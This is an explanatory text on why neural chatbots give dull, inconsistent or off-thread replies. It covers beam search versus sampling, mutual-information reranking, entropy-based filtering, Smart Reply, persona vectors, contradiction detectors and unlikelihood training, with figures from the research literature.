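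A reply that people give only occasionally can become the only one that beam search returns. Suppose that people answer a certain message with "I don't know" 2% of the time, and that the other 98% of replies are specific but worded in 9,800 different ways, each with a probability of 0.0001. If the network has learned these probabilities exactly, "I don't know" is 200 times as probable as any other single reply, so beam search returns it every time, provided the search finds it. Sampling returns it 2% of the time, as often as people say it. Together, the specific replies are 49 times as probable as "I don't know", but beam search looks for the single most probable reply and doesn't add their probabilities.

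Even a mild preference for probable replies can make generic replies too common again. Meena draws 20 replies and keeps the most probable. In the invented example, at least one of the 20 would be "I don't know" in 33% of cases (1 − 0.98^20), and Meena's rule would then select it. That is more than 16 times the human rate of 2%, even without Meena's slightly lowered temperature.

### Scoring by mutual information

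Li and colleagues' remedy compares how probable a reply is after this message with how probable it is in general. If S is the message and T the reply, the pointwise mutual information between them is

log [p(S, T) / (p(S) p(T))] = log p(T|S) − log p(T).

The two sides are equal because p(S, T) = p(S) p(T|S). The result is zero if the message makes no difference to the reply's probability, and positive if the message makes the reply more likely. Li and colleagues add a weight, λ, to control the size of the penalty for common replies:

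score = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T).

In the invented example, suppose "I don't know" has an overall probability of 0.0045 (the share of subtitle sentences containing the phrase, used here as a rough stand-in) and each specific reply has an overall probability of 0.000001. The message then makes "I don't know" about 4.4 times as likely as usual, but makes each specific reply 100 times as likely. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

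| λ | "I don't know" | Each specific reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.91 | −9.21 |
| 0.5 | −1.21 | −2.30 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 4.61 |

The chatbot chooses the specific reply when −9.21 + 13.82λ is greater than −3.91 + 5.40λ, that is, when λ is above about 0.63. Below that value, the penalty narrows the gap between the two scores, but the chatbot still gives the generic reply.

The second version of the score comes from Bayes' theorem, which gives

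log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T).

Putting this into the score produces

score = (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S).

The last term is the same for every candidate reply, so the program can ignore it. The remaining terms balance how well the reply follows from the message against how easily one could guess the message from the reply. "I don't know" is a poor clue to the message because it could follow almost anything. If every probability were exact, both versions would rank the replies in the same order. In practice, separate networks estimate the probabilities, each with its own errors, and each version needs a different search method.

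The penalty on p(T) can produce ungrammatical replies, because fluent sentences have a higher p(T) than garbled ones. Suppose a garbled string has a probability of 10^−9 after the message and 10^−12 in general, perhaps because it repeats some of the message's words. The message makes this string 1,000 times as likely but makes the specific replies only 100 times as likely, so at λ = 1 the garbled string scores higher than they do. Li and colleagues argue that a λ below 1 should prevent this in theory, because p(T|S) is so low for garbled sentences, but they found that ungrammatical replies still occurred. In this example, the garbled string scores highest when λ is above 0.83, and only values between about 0.63 and 0.83 would avoid both the dull reply and the garbled one.

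They solved this by penalising only the first few words of the reply. Those words largely determine what follows, so penalising them increases variety the most. The garbling tended to appear later, especially in long replies, where the decoder depends less on the original message and more on the words it has already produced.

With the second version, a program can't calculate p(S|T) until it has a complete reply, so the score can't guide a word-by-word search. Li and colleagues therefore generated a long list of candidates with ordinary beam search, then reranked them using another network they had trained to predict messages from replies. DialoGPT's reranker later worked on the same principle. Beam search usually produces grammatical candidates, but if they are all dull, the reranker will still choose a dull one.

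Neither version changes how the network learns. Li and colleagues used the usual maximum likelihood training and applied the score only when choosing a reply, partly so that they could vary λ without retraining. In their 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues object that training therefore never pushes the network to produce informative replies, and that a score with an adjustable λ departs from true mutual information. Their method rewards the network for mutual information during training, which is a form of feedback.

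### More variety, and some invented answers

Li and colleagues tested both versions on Twitter conversations, using 23 million examples for training. They measured variety with distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of words generated. They also reported BLEU, which is based on overlap with human replies and is a weak measure of conversation quality.

| System | BLEU | distinct-2 |
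|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, beam search | 4.31 | .107 |
| Ordinary network, greedy decoding | 4.51 | .148 |
| Penalty on common replies | 4.86 | .175 |
| Reranking by how well the reply predicts the message | 5.22 | .270 |
| Ritter and colleagues' translation system | 3.60 | .351 |
| Translation system with neural reranking | 4.44 | .358 |

Greedy decoding did better than beam search on both measures. This fits the invented example, since greedy decoding searches less thoroughly and so is more likely to miss the dull reply at the top. Reranking improved BLEU further and more than doubled distinct-2. Some of the BLEU gain was to be expected, because Li and colleagues had tuned the weights in their scores, including one for reply length, to maximise BLEU on a separate set of conversations.

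The translation systems had the most varied output, but people didn't like it best. Five judges compared each pair of replies for 1,000 test messages. The reranked replies had an average advantage of 0.29 over the plain translation system, 0.11 over the ordinary network with beam search and 0.08 over greedy decoding. These figures probably overstate the advantage somewhat, because the judges had instructions to prefer specific replies to generic ones and the test conversations were chosen partly for being interesting.

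On film dialogue, penalizing common replies worked better than reranking. The penalty raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74 and distinct-2 from .0136 to .066, while reranking reached only 1.44 and .0303. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtitle network's candidate lists, which they say were too dull for reranking to help much.

Several of the new replies are livelier but don't answer the question any better. Asked "How much time do you have here?", the ordinary network produced "I don't know" and the penalised version "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." On Twitter, somebody asked how long it takes to learn a drill. The ordinary reply was "I don't even know", and reranking replaced it with "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which mentions time but doesn't answer the question. When the message asked for a name, the new score moved "Blue!", "Peter" and "Tyler" to the top of the list. Mutual information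 measures how strongly a reply depends on the message, and a false name depends on the question as much as a true one. When the chatbot has no name, the score therefore replaces an evasive reply with an invented name.

### Many possible replies to one message

Li and colleagues blame the training objective, since maximising the probability of a reply given a message favours replies that are probable after almost any message. Another possible cause is the data. The same kind of network translates quite well, and an obvious difference is that a sentence has only a few good translations, while a message can have many unrelated replies.

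Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested this by making translation more like conversation. They took 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences and randomly reassigned some of the German sentences to different English ones. They then trained the same network on data with different amounts of shuffling and, for comparison, on 221,000 exchanges from films.

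| Training data | Output length, % of human text | Entropy of output words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 81.3 | 7.92 | 1.84 |
| Translation, no shuffling | 98.9 | 9.98 | 27.2 |
| 25% shuffled | 97.9 | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| 50% shuffled | 96.6 | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| 75% shuffled | 92.6 | 9.39 | 17.2 |
| 100% shuffled | 74.0 | 4.46 | .024 |

Entropy here measures how widely the output spreads over the vocabulary, so low entropy means the network keeps using the same words. Length and entropy fell as shuffling increased, and Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that having many plausible replies could be one cause of dull ones.

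However, the fully shuffled result is weak evidence for that. After full shuffling, an English sentence contains no information about the German sentence it is paired with, so the best a network can do is ignore the input and learn how common each German sentence is overall. Mutual information is then zero for every pair. In conversation, by contrast, a question about a name makes names much more likely in the reply.

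Partial shuffling is closer to conversation, but it had little effect. With a quarter of the pairs shuffled, output length fell by one percentage point and entropy by 0.17. About three quarters of the total fall in length and nine tenths of the fall in entropy came in the last step, from 75% to 100%. Even at 75%, a quarter of the sentences still have their true translation, while the wrong ones are scattered over millions of alternatives, so the true translation can remain the most probable output. Shuffling adds noise around one right answer, whereas a message such as "What are you going to do?" has many right answers. The experiment shows that a network falls back on common sentences when its input carries no information, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the input carries some.

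*Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) reviews three proposed causes of generic replies. The first is the objective that Li and colleagues criticise. The second is that the message influences the decoder too weakly, which some researchers try to correct with additional attention. The third is a lack of variability in the network, which others address by feeding it a random input. Jiang and de Rijke point out that the variety then comes from the random input, while the underlying network stays the same.

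They add a fourth candidate, over-confidence. In an example reply, the highest word probability kept rising with each step, and the later words became repetitive or irrelevant. They suggest penalizing the model in training when it concentrates probability on too few words, but had not tested whether this makes replies less dull. Rising probabilities are also hard to interpret by themselves. After "I don't", the word "know" is quite likely, so a perfect imitator would also give it a high probability.

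### Removing the dull examples

If dull training examples cause dull replies, developers could delete them. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, found a way to do this without asking people to label anything. For each message s in the data, they looked at all the replies t that followed it and calculated

H(s) = −Σ p(t|s) log₂ p(t|s).

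A message that always receives the same reply has an entropy of 0. One that appears three times with three different replies has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The entropy of each reply was calculated in the same way, from the messages that led to it. A reply such as "I don't know" has high entropy because it follows many different messages.

The main dataset, DailyDialog, contains 90,000 utterances from everyday conversations. About 87% of the utterances had zero entropy, nearly always because each was paired with only one other utterance. The message with the highest entropy was "yes.", followed by "thank you." and "why?". "Yes." appeared 173 times as a message and had an entropy of 7.06 bits, equivalent to about 133 equally likely replies.

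Csaky and colleagues removed every pair whose reply had an entropy above 1 bit, which was 6.98% of the data. They trained a transformer on the rest and tested it on unfiltered conversations, using greedy decoding. Average reply length rose from 8.6 to 10.9 words, closer to the 14.1 words of human replies. BLEU-1, the version that counts single words, rose from .142 to .161. Distinct-2 hardly changed, from .149 to .150. Filtering by the entropy of the message instead of the reply helped less.

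The results on noisier data were mixed. On Twitter, the same kind of filtering raised the average reply length from 20.6 to 29.0 words, but human replies averaged only 14.0, so filtering moved the model further from human length. Distinct-2 fell from .0062 to .0046. Csaky and colleagues did not ask people to judge the replies, and their random samples suggest that specific replies can still be off topic. In response to a message about improving one's grades, the unfiltered model produced "i want to be a great singer", and the filtered model produced a claim to be experienced in "that position".

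Exact matching is also a crude way to recognise a dull utterance. "Hi Craig, how are you?" may occur only once and so have zero entropy, even though people often greet each other like this. Csaky and colleagues tried grouping similar sentences first, but the groups were noisy and this worked less well than exact matching.

Filtering changes the conversations that the network imitates. A perfect imitator of the filtered data would give fewer generic replies than people do, including fewer honest admissions of ignorance and fewer plain answers such as "yes". Filtering therefore doesn't make the imitation of people more accurate, though it may be worthwhile for a chatbot that is supposed to be entertaining.

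### Is the model wrong, or the search?

In the invented example, the network is perfect and the search causes the whole problem. Researchers can check how much the search matters in a real network by studying translation, where they know roughly what good output looks like. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a sentence's probability, so the program can discard a partial sentence and all its continuations once it is less probable than the best complete translation found so far.

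The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 test sentences. Ordinary beam search with ten partial translations never returned an empty one, because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of sentences. Exact search always finds that output, but its translations were far worse, with a BLEU score of 2.1 against 30.3 for beam search.

This is partly a fault in the network, because a translator almost never leaves a sentence blank, but the fault can be tiny. Suppose each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.6. The whole sentence then has a probability of 0.6^20, or about 0.00004. If the network wrongly gives the empty translation a probability of 0.0001, exact search will return it every time, while sampling will return it about once in 10,000 attempts.

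Length explains much of the problem in translation. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations as long as the human one, it scored 37.9 on a subset of the test sentences, slightly above beam search at 37.0. So the most probable translation of the right length was usually good. Fixing the length would not be enough in conversation, because "I don't know" still came first in Li and colleagues' rankings, which already used averages per word.

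Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied open-ended writing, which, like conversation, has many acceptable continuations. They gave GPT-2 the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 passages with different decoding rules. Beam search produced bland, often repetitive text, and GPT-2 assigned its words much higher probabilities than the words people had written. People mix predictable words with surprising ones, so a typical human passage has a lower probability than the passage beam search finds.

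Pure sampling had the opposite problem, producing text that was less probable than human text and often incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the thousands of unlikely words available at each step, whose small probabilities the network estimates poorly. If each step had a 1% chance of drawing an unsuitable word, about 18% of 20-word replies would contain at least one, compared with about 87% of 200-word passages. Short chat replies should therefore suffer less from pure sampling than long articles.

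Holtzman and colleagues' solution, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, and samples only from those. Suppose the possible next words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the chosen total is 0.9. The program keeps the first three words, whose probabilities sum to 0.95, and divides each probability by 0.95 so that they sum to 1 again. It keeps fewer words when the probability is concentrated on a few of them. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) helped explain why such methods work by proving that discarding words below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining word could really occur there, although it also discards some valid words.

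Removing unlikely options does little to make the dull reply common again. In the invented example, removing the least likely tenth of the replies would raise the share of "I don't know" only from 2% to 2.2%.

Li and colleagues rejected sampling as a solution. They argued that researchers should find the right objective and optimise it exactly, instead of adding noise to the wrong one. That makes sense if there is a best reply to find. But if the aim is to reply as people do, sampling from the learned distribution does so directly, and the randomness reflects the variety in what people say.

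### Smart Reply and "I love you"

Google had the same problem while developing Smart Reply, a feature that suggested three short replies to an email and launched in its Inbox app in November 2015. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) describes an early prototype, a sequence-to-sequence network, that suggested "I love you" in response to "seemingly anything". Analysis showed that the network was behaving as it was trained to. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common in email, so they were safe choices when the network was uncertain.

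The engineers fixed this by adjusting each reply's probability for how common the reply is overall, the same idea as Li and colleagues' penalty on p(T). *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) shows the effect on suggestions for "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" Before the adjustment, the top reply was "Yes, I'll be there." and "Yes!" was tenth. Afterwards, "Sure, I'll be there." came first and "Yes!" was no longer in the top ten.

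The overall frequency of a reply predicts surprisingly well whether someone will send it. When Kannan and colleagues ranked possible email replies by frequency alone, the reply the person actually sent was in the top ten 32.1% of the time. The figure for their network, which took the incoming email as input, was 48.3%. A network that learned nothing from the email would still score fairly well on this test while suggesting the same few replies to everyone.

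The adjustment didn't make the three suggestions different from each other. The prototype had offered sets such as "How about tomorrow?", "Wanna get together tomorrow?" and "I suggest we meet tomorrow." Kannan and colleagues grouped replies by intent, starting from about 100 groups with a few hand-picked examples each, and allowed only one suggestion from each group. The network also strongly favoured positive replies, so if the top suggestions were all positive, the program ran it again on negative replies only and used the best one as the third suggestion. For the meeting, the final suggestions were "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

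Removing these rules for variety reduced the click rate on suggestions by about 7.5% in relative terms. The rules also help when the right answer depends on facts missing from the email. The network has no access to the user's calendar, so when an email asks whether the user is free tomorrow, the program offers both a yes and a no and lets the user choose. By 2016, Smart Reply was used in 10% of mobile replies in Inbox.

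The finished product may have used some feedback. In its launch announcement, *Computer, respond to this email*, Google credited comments from its employees for the disappearance of "I love you" and said that the replies users chose or ignored would help improve later suggestions. The two accounts are compatible, since employees could have reported the problem and engineers could then have fixed it by adjusting for frequency.

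### How often a perfect imitator would be dull

A model that imitates people perfectly and samples its replies would say "I don't know" as often as people do after the same message. In the invented example this is 2% of the time, and better prediction would not lower it. If the decoding rule always picked the most probable reply, the same model would say it every time, so better imitation can't prevent generic replies that come from the decoding rule.

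Generic replies come partly from weak networks. A network that extracts little from the message has to rely on how common each reply is overall, as Wei and colleagues' network did after full shuffling. This probably contributed to the "I love you" reply. A perfect imitator wouldn't give that reply a high probability after a colleague's question about a meeting, because people hardly ever send it there. More context, a larger network or better data should reduce this kind of error, even with the same decoding rule.

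These two causes imply different results for the base models of 2026. If a model's probabilities are close to the human ones, its sampled replies should be generic about as often as human replies, but its most probable replies should still be duller. Researchers could test this by giving a base model real messages, sampling several replies to each, and comparing how often those replies and people's replies are generic. Holtzman and colleagues' results can't settle the question because they come from GPT-2 and web documents instead of conversations. Today's assistants wouldn't be a clean test either, because feedback can separately make their replies more alike.

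## Replies without a stable speaker

The model that Vinyals and Le trained on subtitles called itself a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?" Each answer is fine by itself, but the two don't fit one persona (the identity, history and opinions that a speaker's replies imply). Vinyals and Le expected this inconsistency from such a simple model and dataset, and thought it might be a bigger problem than the model's short and sometimes unsatisfying answers.

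The fault also appeared in a network that Li, Galley and colleagues trained on 25 million Twitter conversations for *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016). The network answered Los Angeles when asked where it lived, Madrid when asked in which city, and England when asked in which country. It gave its age as 16 and then as 18, and said in one answer that it had studied psychology and in another that it had studied English literature.

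### Many people behind one "I"

The training data contain replies from many people, all of whom call themselves "I". *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as a model averaged over many different speakers. From replies to questions about jobs, the model learns how often people name each job, but the data don't specify which of those people it should be.

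Suppose that people in the data have 50 equally common jobs, and that the model samples two answers without seeing the first when it gives the second. The second answer then matches the first 1 time in 50, or 2% of the time. More generally, if a share p(i) of people have job i, the chance of agreement is

Σ p(i)², with the sum running over all jobs.

If half the people were students and the rest were spread evenly over the other 49 jobs, the two answers would agree about 26% of the time. A model can therefore seem consistent on questions that most people answer the same way. Li and colleagues give the example of "I'm not pregnant", which is a safe answer for almost everyone.

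A model can contradict itself even without random sampling. Greedy decoding always gives the same reply to the same words, but it can give different replies to "what is your job?" and "what do you do?". If lawyers narrowly outnumber doctors among people who answered the first question in the training transcripts, and doctors narrowly outnumber lawyers for the second, a greedy model will claim to be a lawyer in one reply and a doctor in the other whenever someone asks both.

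The subtitle model also received only the previous sentence as input, so "i'm a lawyer" was no longer included when the second question arrived. This limit was separate from the model's objective, which favours consistency when the earlier answer is in the input. For a perfect imitator choosing among 50 equally likely jobs, the probability of "lawyer" would be 2% at first, nearly 100% once that answer was in the input, and 2% again in a new conversation.

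### A vector for each speaker

Li and colleagues tried telling the network who was speaking. Twitter records the author of every reply, so they collected about 24.7 million short exchanges in which the replies came from 74,003 users. Each of these users had taken part in at least 60 exchanges. The method works as follows:

1. Every user gets a vector, a list of numbers that is random at first.
2. The encoder reads the message in the usual way.
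3. At each word of the reply, the decoder combines its previous hidden state, the latest word and the vector of the user who wrote the reply.
4. Backpropagation adjusts that vector along with the rest of the network, using the ordinary loss. All of a user's replies adjust the same vector.
5. To generate a reply, the program selects a user and gives the decoder that user's vector.

Users who write similar replies end up with similar vectors, without anyone having to label them by age or country. This lets the network use one user's replies to fill gaps in another's. If one British-sounding user has said "in the UK" when asked where they live, the network can give a similar answer for another British-sounding user who was never asked.

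Giving the model the speaker's identity lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2, a reduction of about 0.11 nats per word. BLEU rose from 0.92% to 1.12% with ordinary decoding, and from 1.41% to 1.66% when Li and colleagues reranked replies by how well they predicted the message.

The consistency test used 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in. Five judges compared answers from the network with speaker vectors and the ordinary network, for 20 users per pair. They judged the network with speaker vectors at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases, excluding ties, where no difference would give 50%. Clear wins were rare for either network, at 6.1% with speaker vectors and 1.6% without.

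The sample answers suggest why the gain was modest. For one user, the network consistently gave England, London, business studies and an age of 18. For another, it gave Indonesia as the hometown and Jakarta as the current city, then replied "England, you?" when asked where the user was from. It also gave that user's age as 18 and later as 16. Li and colleagues see the method as a trade-off between a model of one person and a general conversational model, and the general model seems to have determined some of the second user's answers.

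A second version combines the speaker's vector v(i) with the listener's vector v(j) as tanh(W₁v(i) + W₂v(j)), where W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. Li and colleagues tested it on 13 characters from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Given "Do you love me?" from Emily, the model sometimes added her name to the reply. Perplexity was 25.0, against 25.4 with the speaker's vector alone and 27.3 with neither, so most of the improvement came from the speaker's vector. The scripts contained 69,565 turns, which may have been too few to learn how each character talks to each of the others.

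### Personas written in plain text

Learning a speaker vector takes dozens of replies from a real person, and a developer can't read the vector or write one by hand. Zhang and colleagues described the speaker in ordinary sentences instead. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Other workers, told to get to know each other, then played these characters in pairs. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, has 10,907 conversations and 162,064 utterances.

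People given a description tend to repeat its words, so a network could succeed by matching those words. Zhang and colleagues therefore had another group of workers rewrite every persona. "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

Without a persona, the sequence-to-sequence network had a perplexity of 38.08. Adding the persona to the start of its input worsened the perplexity to 40.53. A network that stored the persona sentences separately and could look them up as it wrote each word reached 34.54. With the rewritten personas, it managed only 38.21, no better than having no persona, so much of the original gain depended on words the personas shared with the conversations.

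Crowdworkers talked to the models, rated their consistency from 1 to 5, and then guessed which of two personas the other speaker had been playing.

| Speaker | Consistency | Correct persona guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.36 | 95% |
| Persona-Chat network, no persona | 2.98 | 51% |
| Persona-Chat network with a persona | 3.14 | 72% |
| Twitter model | 1.95 | 57% |
| Subtitle model (2018 data) | 2.15 | 35% |

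The persona made the speaker easier to recognise, but it is unclear whether it made the speaker more consistent. Each score comes from about 100 conversations, and ratings varied so much between conversations that a difference of 0.16 could easily be due to chance. The training data had a much larger effect. Even without a persona, the network trained on Persona-Chat scored about a point higher than the Twitter model, perhaps because its training conversations were all between two people introducing themselves.

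### Catching contradictions before they go out

If a model doesn't reliably stay in character, a second network can check its replies. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) treated this check as a standard language task: classifying whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Two sentences counted as contradictory if the same person was unlikely to say both, so "i'm a lawyer" contradicts "i'm a doctor" even though somebody could be both.

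To build training examples, workers reduced each persona sentence in Persona-Chat to a simple fact, such as (i, have_pet, dog). Sentences that share a fact entail each other. Changing part of a fact gives a contradiction: "like" becomes "dislike", "short" becomes "tall", or three sisters become four. This produced 310,110 training pairs. The best detector was right on 88.2% of test pairs, compared with 46.4% for a network trained on sentence pairs from image captions.

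Welleck and colleagues then used the detector to rerank the replies of a model that chooses from a list of candidates. If s(i) is a candidate's original score and c(i) is the detector's confidence that it contradicts the persona, the new score is

s(i) − λ(s(1) − s(k)) · c(i),

where s(1) and s(k) are the original scores of the first and kth candidates. They used λ = 1 and k = 10, so a top candidate that certainly contradicts the persona drops to the score of the tenth. On test questions about possessions, the share of contradictory top choices fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. These lists deliberately included ten contradictory candidates out of 31. In open conversations with people, the estimated share of contradictory replies fell less steeply, from 25% to 16%.

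Persona facts cover only some contradictions. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, asked people to continue existing conversations so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said. The dataset, DECODE, contains 17,713 such conversations. Their best detector compares the latest utterance u(n) with each of the speaker's earlier utterances u(i) separately, and takes the highest result:

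probability of contradiction = max over i of f(u(i), u(n)).

A detector that read the whole conversation as one text scored 96.9% on the main test, against 93.2% for one that compared utterances in pairs. But when Nie and colleagues deleted the lines that the last utterance contradicted, the whole-text detector correctly found no contradiction in only 34.4% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the pairwise detector. The whole-text detector had apparently learned what deliberately contradictory lines tend to sound like. On real conversations between people and chatbots, half of which ended in a contradiction, the pairwise detector was right 84.7% of the time and the whole-text detector 70.0%.

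Contradictions are much rarer in actual chatbot conversations than in that balanced test, which makes false alarms a problem. The full set of conversations had 381 contradictions among 8,933 utterances, even though some workers had been told to provoke them. The detector found 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

Nie and colleagues also used their contradiction detector to rerank replies from BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, in conversations chosen so that half contained a contradiction. With sampling from the 40 most probable words at each step, reranking cut the contradiction rate from 29.0% to 1.1% as measured by the detector, but only from 31.8% to 25.6% as judged by people. Reranking selected replies that the detector passed, and most of the remaining contradictions were ones the detector couldn't detect.

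### Training against contradictions

Reranking leaves the network's probabilities as they were. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, changed them by adding examples of what not to say. For a contradictory sentence y after the text x, the extra penalty is

−Σ log(1 − p(y(t) | x, earlier words of y)), with the sum running over the words y(t).

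A word with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the penalty, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.11. The ordinary loss still raises the probability of what people said. The contradictory sentences also came from people, through the Dialogue NLI data, so this use of the penalty doesn't involve feedback on the model's own replies. (To reduce repetition, the same researchers applied it to text that the model had generated, which does.)

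Before unlikelihood training, the network rated a neutral next sentence as more likely than a contradictory one in only 18% of pairs. Contradictory sentences had an average perplexity of 12.5, compared with 36.7 for neutral ones. Contradictions tend to reuse the words of the sentence they contradict, which makes them easy to predict. After unlikelihood training, their average perplexity was 248.9, and the network rated the neutral sentence as more likely in 78% of pairs.

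In one example, the ordinary network's predictions barely depended on whether the speaker had said they liked running. It gave "I love running" a perplexity of 26.2 after "I do like running though" and 25.5 after "I do not like running though", so the contradictory reply was slightly more likely than the consistent one. Unlikelihood training changed these perplexities to 3.1 and 226.9.

With the persona and earlier conversation in view, the ordinary network ranked the neutral reply above the contradictory one in about 37% of cases, and the retrained network did so in 69.8%. Perplexity on normal conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.8. But as Nie and colleagues point out, this experiment scored sentences supplied by the researchers and didn't count contradictions in the model's own replies. *MoCoRP* (2025) describes two later systems. BoB applied unlikelihood training with non-dialogue inference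 data, and LMEDR added separate memories for entailment and for the flow of a conversation.

### Twenty questions

All of these methods are meant to give the model one speaker. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests thinking of a language model as holding many possible speakers at once, which the conversation gradually narrows down.

The game of twenty questions shows how a chatbot's replies can lack a stable speaker. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks several yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot might name a pencil, but if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a candle, which fits all the earlier answers equally well. A person playing honestly would have picked an object at the start. The chatbot never wrote one down, and it works out each reply from the text, so several objects can remain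 possible until it names one. If eight remain and are equally likely, two attempts at the last reply will name the same object one time in eight.

A persona works in the same way. The reply "I'm a lawyer" rules out most possible speakers, but it narrows down the speaker's home town and age only as far as lawyers differ from other people in those respects. The model has no hidden biography that settles these details. On this view, the lawyer and the doctor are two of the speakers in the data, and neither answer is a lie about who the model really is.

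One objection is that the model is less consistent than this suggests. If it were narrowing down a set of coherent speakers, the sentence "I love running" should rule out anyone who dislikes running, and vice versa. The network that Li and colleagues started from didn't do this, even with the relevant sentence in its input. The Twitter user who was from both Jakarta and England doesn't look like one coherent person either.

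The objection shows that the view describes weak networks poorly, though it may still describe what they approach as their predictions improve. Andreas's experiment with invented encyclopedia authors supports this, since the network inferred what kind of author it was continuing. But the objection also means that when a model contradicts itself, it may have either switched to another plausible speaker or failed to represent any speaker properly. Failing to represent a speaker is always a failure of imitation, but switching speakers is one only when the earlier answer is in the input.

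### How far longer context helps

Current models can read far more than one previous sentence, so they don't have the subtitle model's limitation within a conversation. A new conversation still starts without any context unless the developer stores the old one or supplies a description.

Having the text available also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, so recent tests look for drift within a conversation. Before each turn, *SPASM* (2026) gives a separate copy of the model the same description and conversation so far, along with a fixed set of questions about the persona. The answers stay out of the conversation. A program turns them into vectors and measures how far they have moved from the answers given at the start. This takes little compute, but "I have a dog" and "I don't have a dog" share most of their words and may get similar vectors, so the measure could miss a reversal.

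*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses such questions, and separately checks each reply against the description and against the speaker's earlier lines. The last check matters because a model can invent a detail that fits its description and later contradict it. *PICon* (2026) criticises earlier tests for asking questions that don't build on one another. A speaker might say she is 25 and later mention twenty years as a surgeon, and only a follow-up question would expose the contradiction. *PICon* also recommends repeating a question to see whether the answer changes, which is close to how Vinyals and Le found their model calling itself a lawyer and then a doctor.

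Tests that supply a persona measure how well a model keeps to an assigned character. To test a base model without a persona, researchers can ask it the same question at the start of many new conversations. If it imitates people well, two of its answers should agree only about as often as those of two randomly chosen people.

Speech models still have trouble staying in an assigned character during conversation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared full-duplex speech models, which listen and speak at the same time, on how well they played characters described in their prompts. PersonaPlex, an earlier model built to take such descriptions, scored 0.552 for consistency with the character's personality and 0.578 for consistency with the character's knowledge. Google's Gemini scored 0.819 and 0.853, and xAI's Grok scored 0.711 and 0.792. Wu and colleagues' own model, called CharDuplex like their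 paper, scored 0.738 and 0.781. They report that it beat Grok on every measure, but its knowledge score was slightly lower than Grok's.

CharDuplex was trained on 40,608 conversations that one language model had written and another had checked, covering 70 characters who did not appear in the test. After this stage, which used only next-word prediction, its average over all four measures was 0.777, compared with 0.651 for PersonaPlex. Adding a reward raised it to 0.785. CharDuplex is also a stronger model in general, answering 74.7% of one set of spoken factual questions correctly against 46.2% for PersonaPlex, so comparing their averages doesn't isolate the effect of the character data.

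## Replies that lose the thread

A model can keep to one character and still lose track of the conversation. It may ignore an earlier turn, such as by asking which restaurant to meet at after a friend has said she is cooking at home. It may also drift off topic, so that after ten turns a conversation about dinner has become one about police work. Drift is harder to notice because each reply fits the one before it. Or the model may get stuck in a loop, repeating the same phrase whatever the other person says. These faults have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

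### Scrambling the earlier turns

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, tested whether models use earlier turns by damaging them. They trained small recurrent networks and transformers on intact conversations. At test time they altered the history and measured how much worse the models predicted the reply a person had given. If scrambling something barely raises perplexity, the model was making little use of it. These are some of their results on the everyday conversations in DailyDialog:

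| Change to the history | Recurrent network with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Keep only the latest turn | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| Remove the latest turn | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| Remove the first turn | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Shuffle the turns | +2.54 | +0.82 |
| Remove all nouns | +2.22 | +2.60 |
| Shuffle the words in every turn | +2.82 | +0.15 |

Removing the nouns worsened the transformer's predictions about 17 times as much as shuffling the words within every turn. Sankar and colleagues suggest that it was learning something like a bag of words, which records which words occurred but not their order. The recurrent network was more sensitive to word order, but it still sometimes gave the same reply whether the words were in order or scrambled, such as "How much is it?" after three turns about buying a silk coat.

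The transformer's predictions hardly depended on word order in the history. The network may have failed to use helpful information, or word order may have added little. "Silk", "coat", "buy" and "want" suggest a shop in any order, and "How much is it?" is a sensible thing for a customer to say next. Training a second network on scrambled histories could separate these explanations. If it predicted replies as well as the first, word order would be of little use to that kind of network on that data. Sankar and colleagues trained all their models on intact text, so their results don't show how much word order could have improved the predictions.

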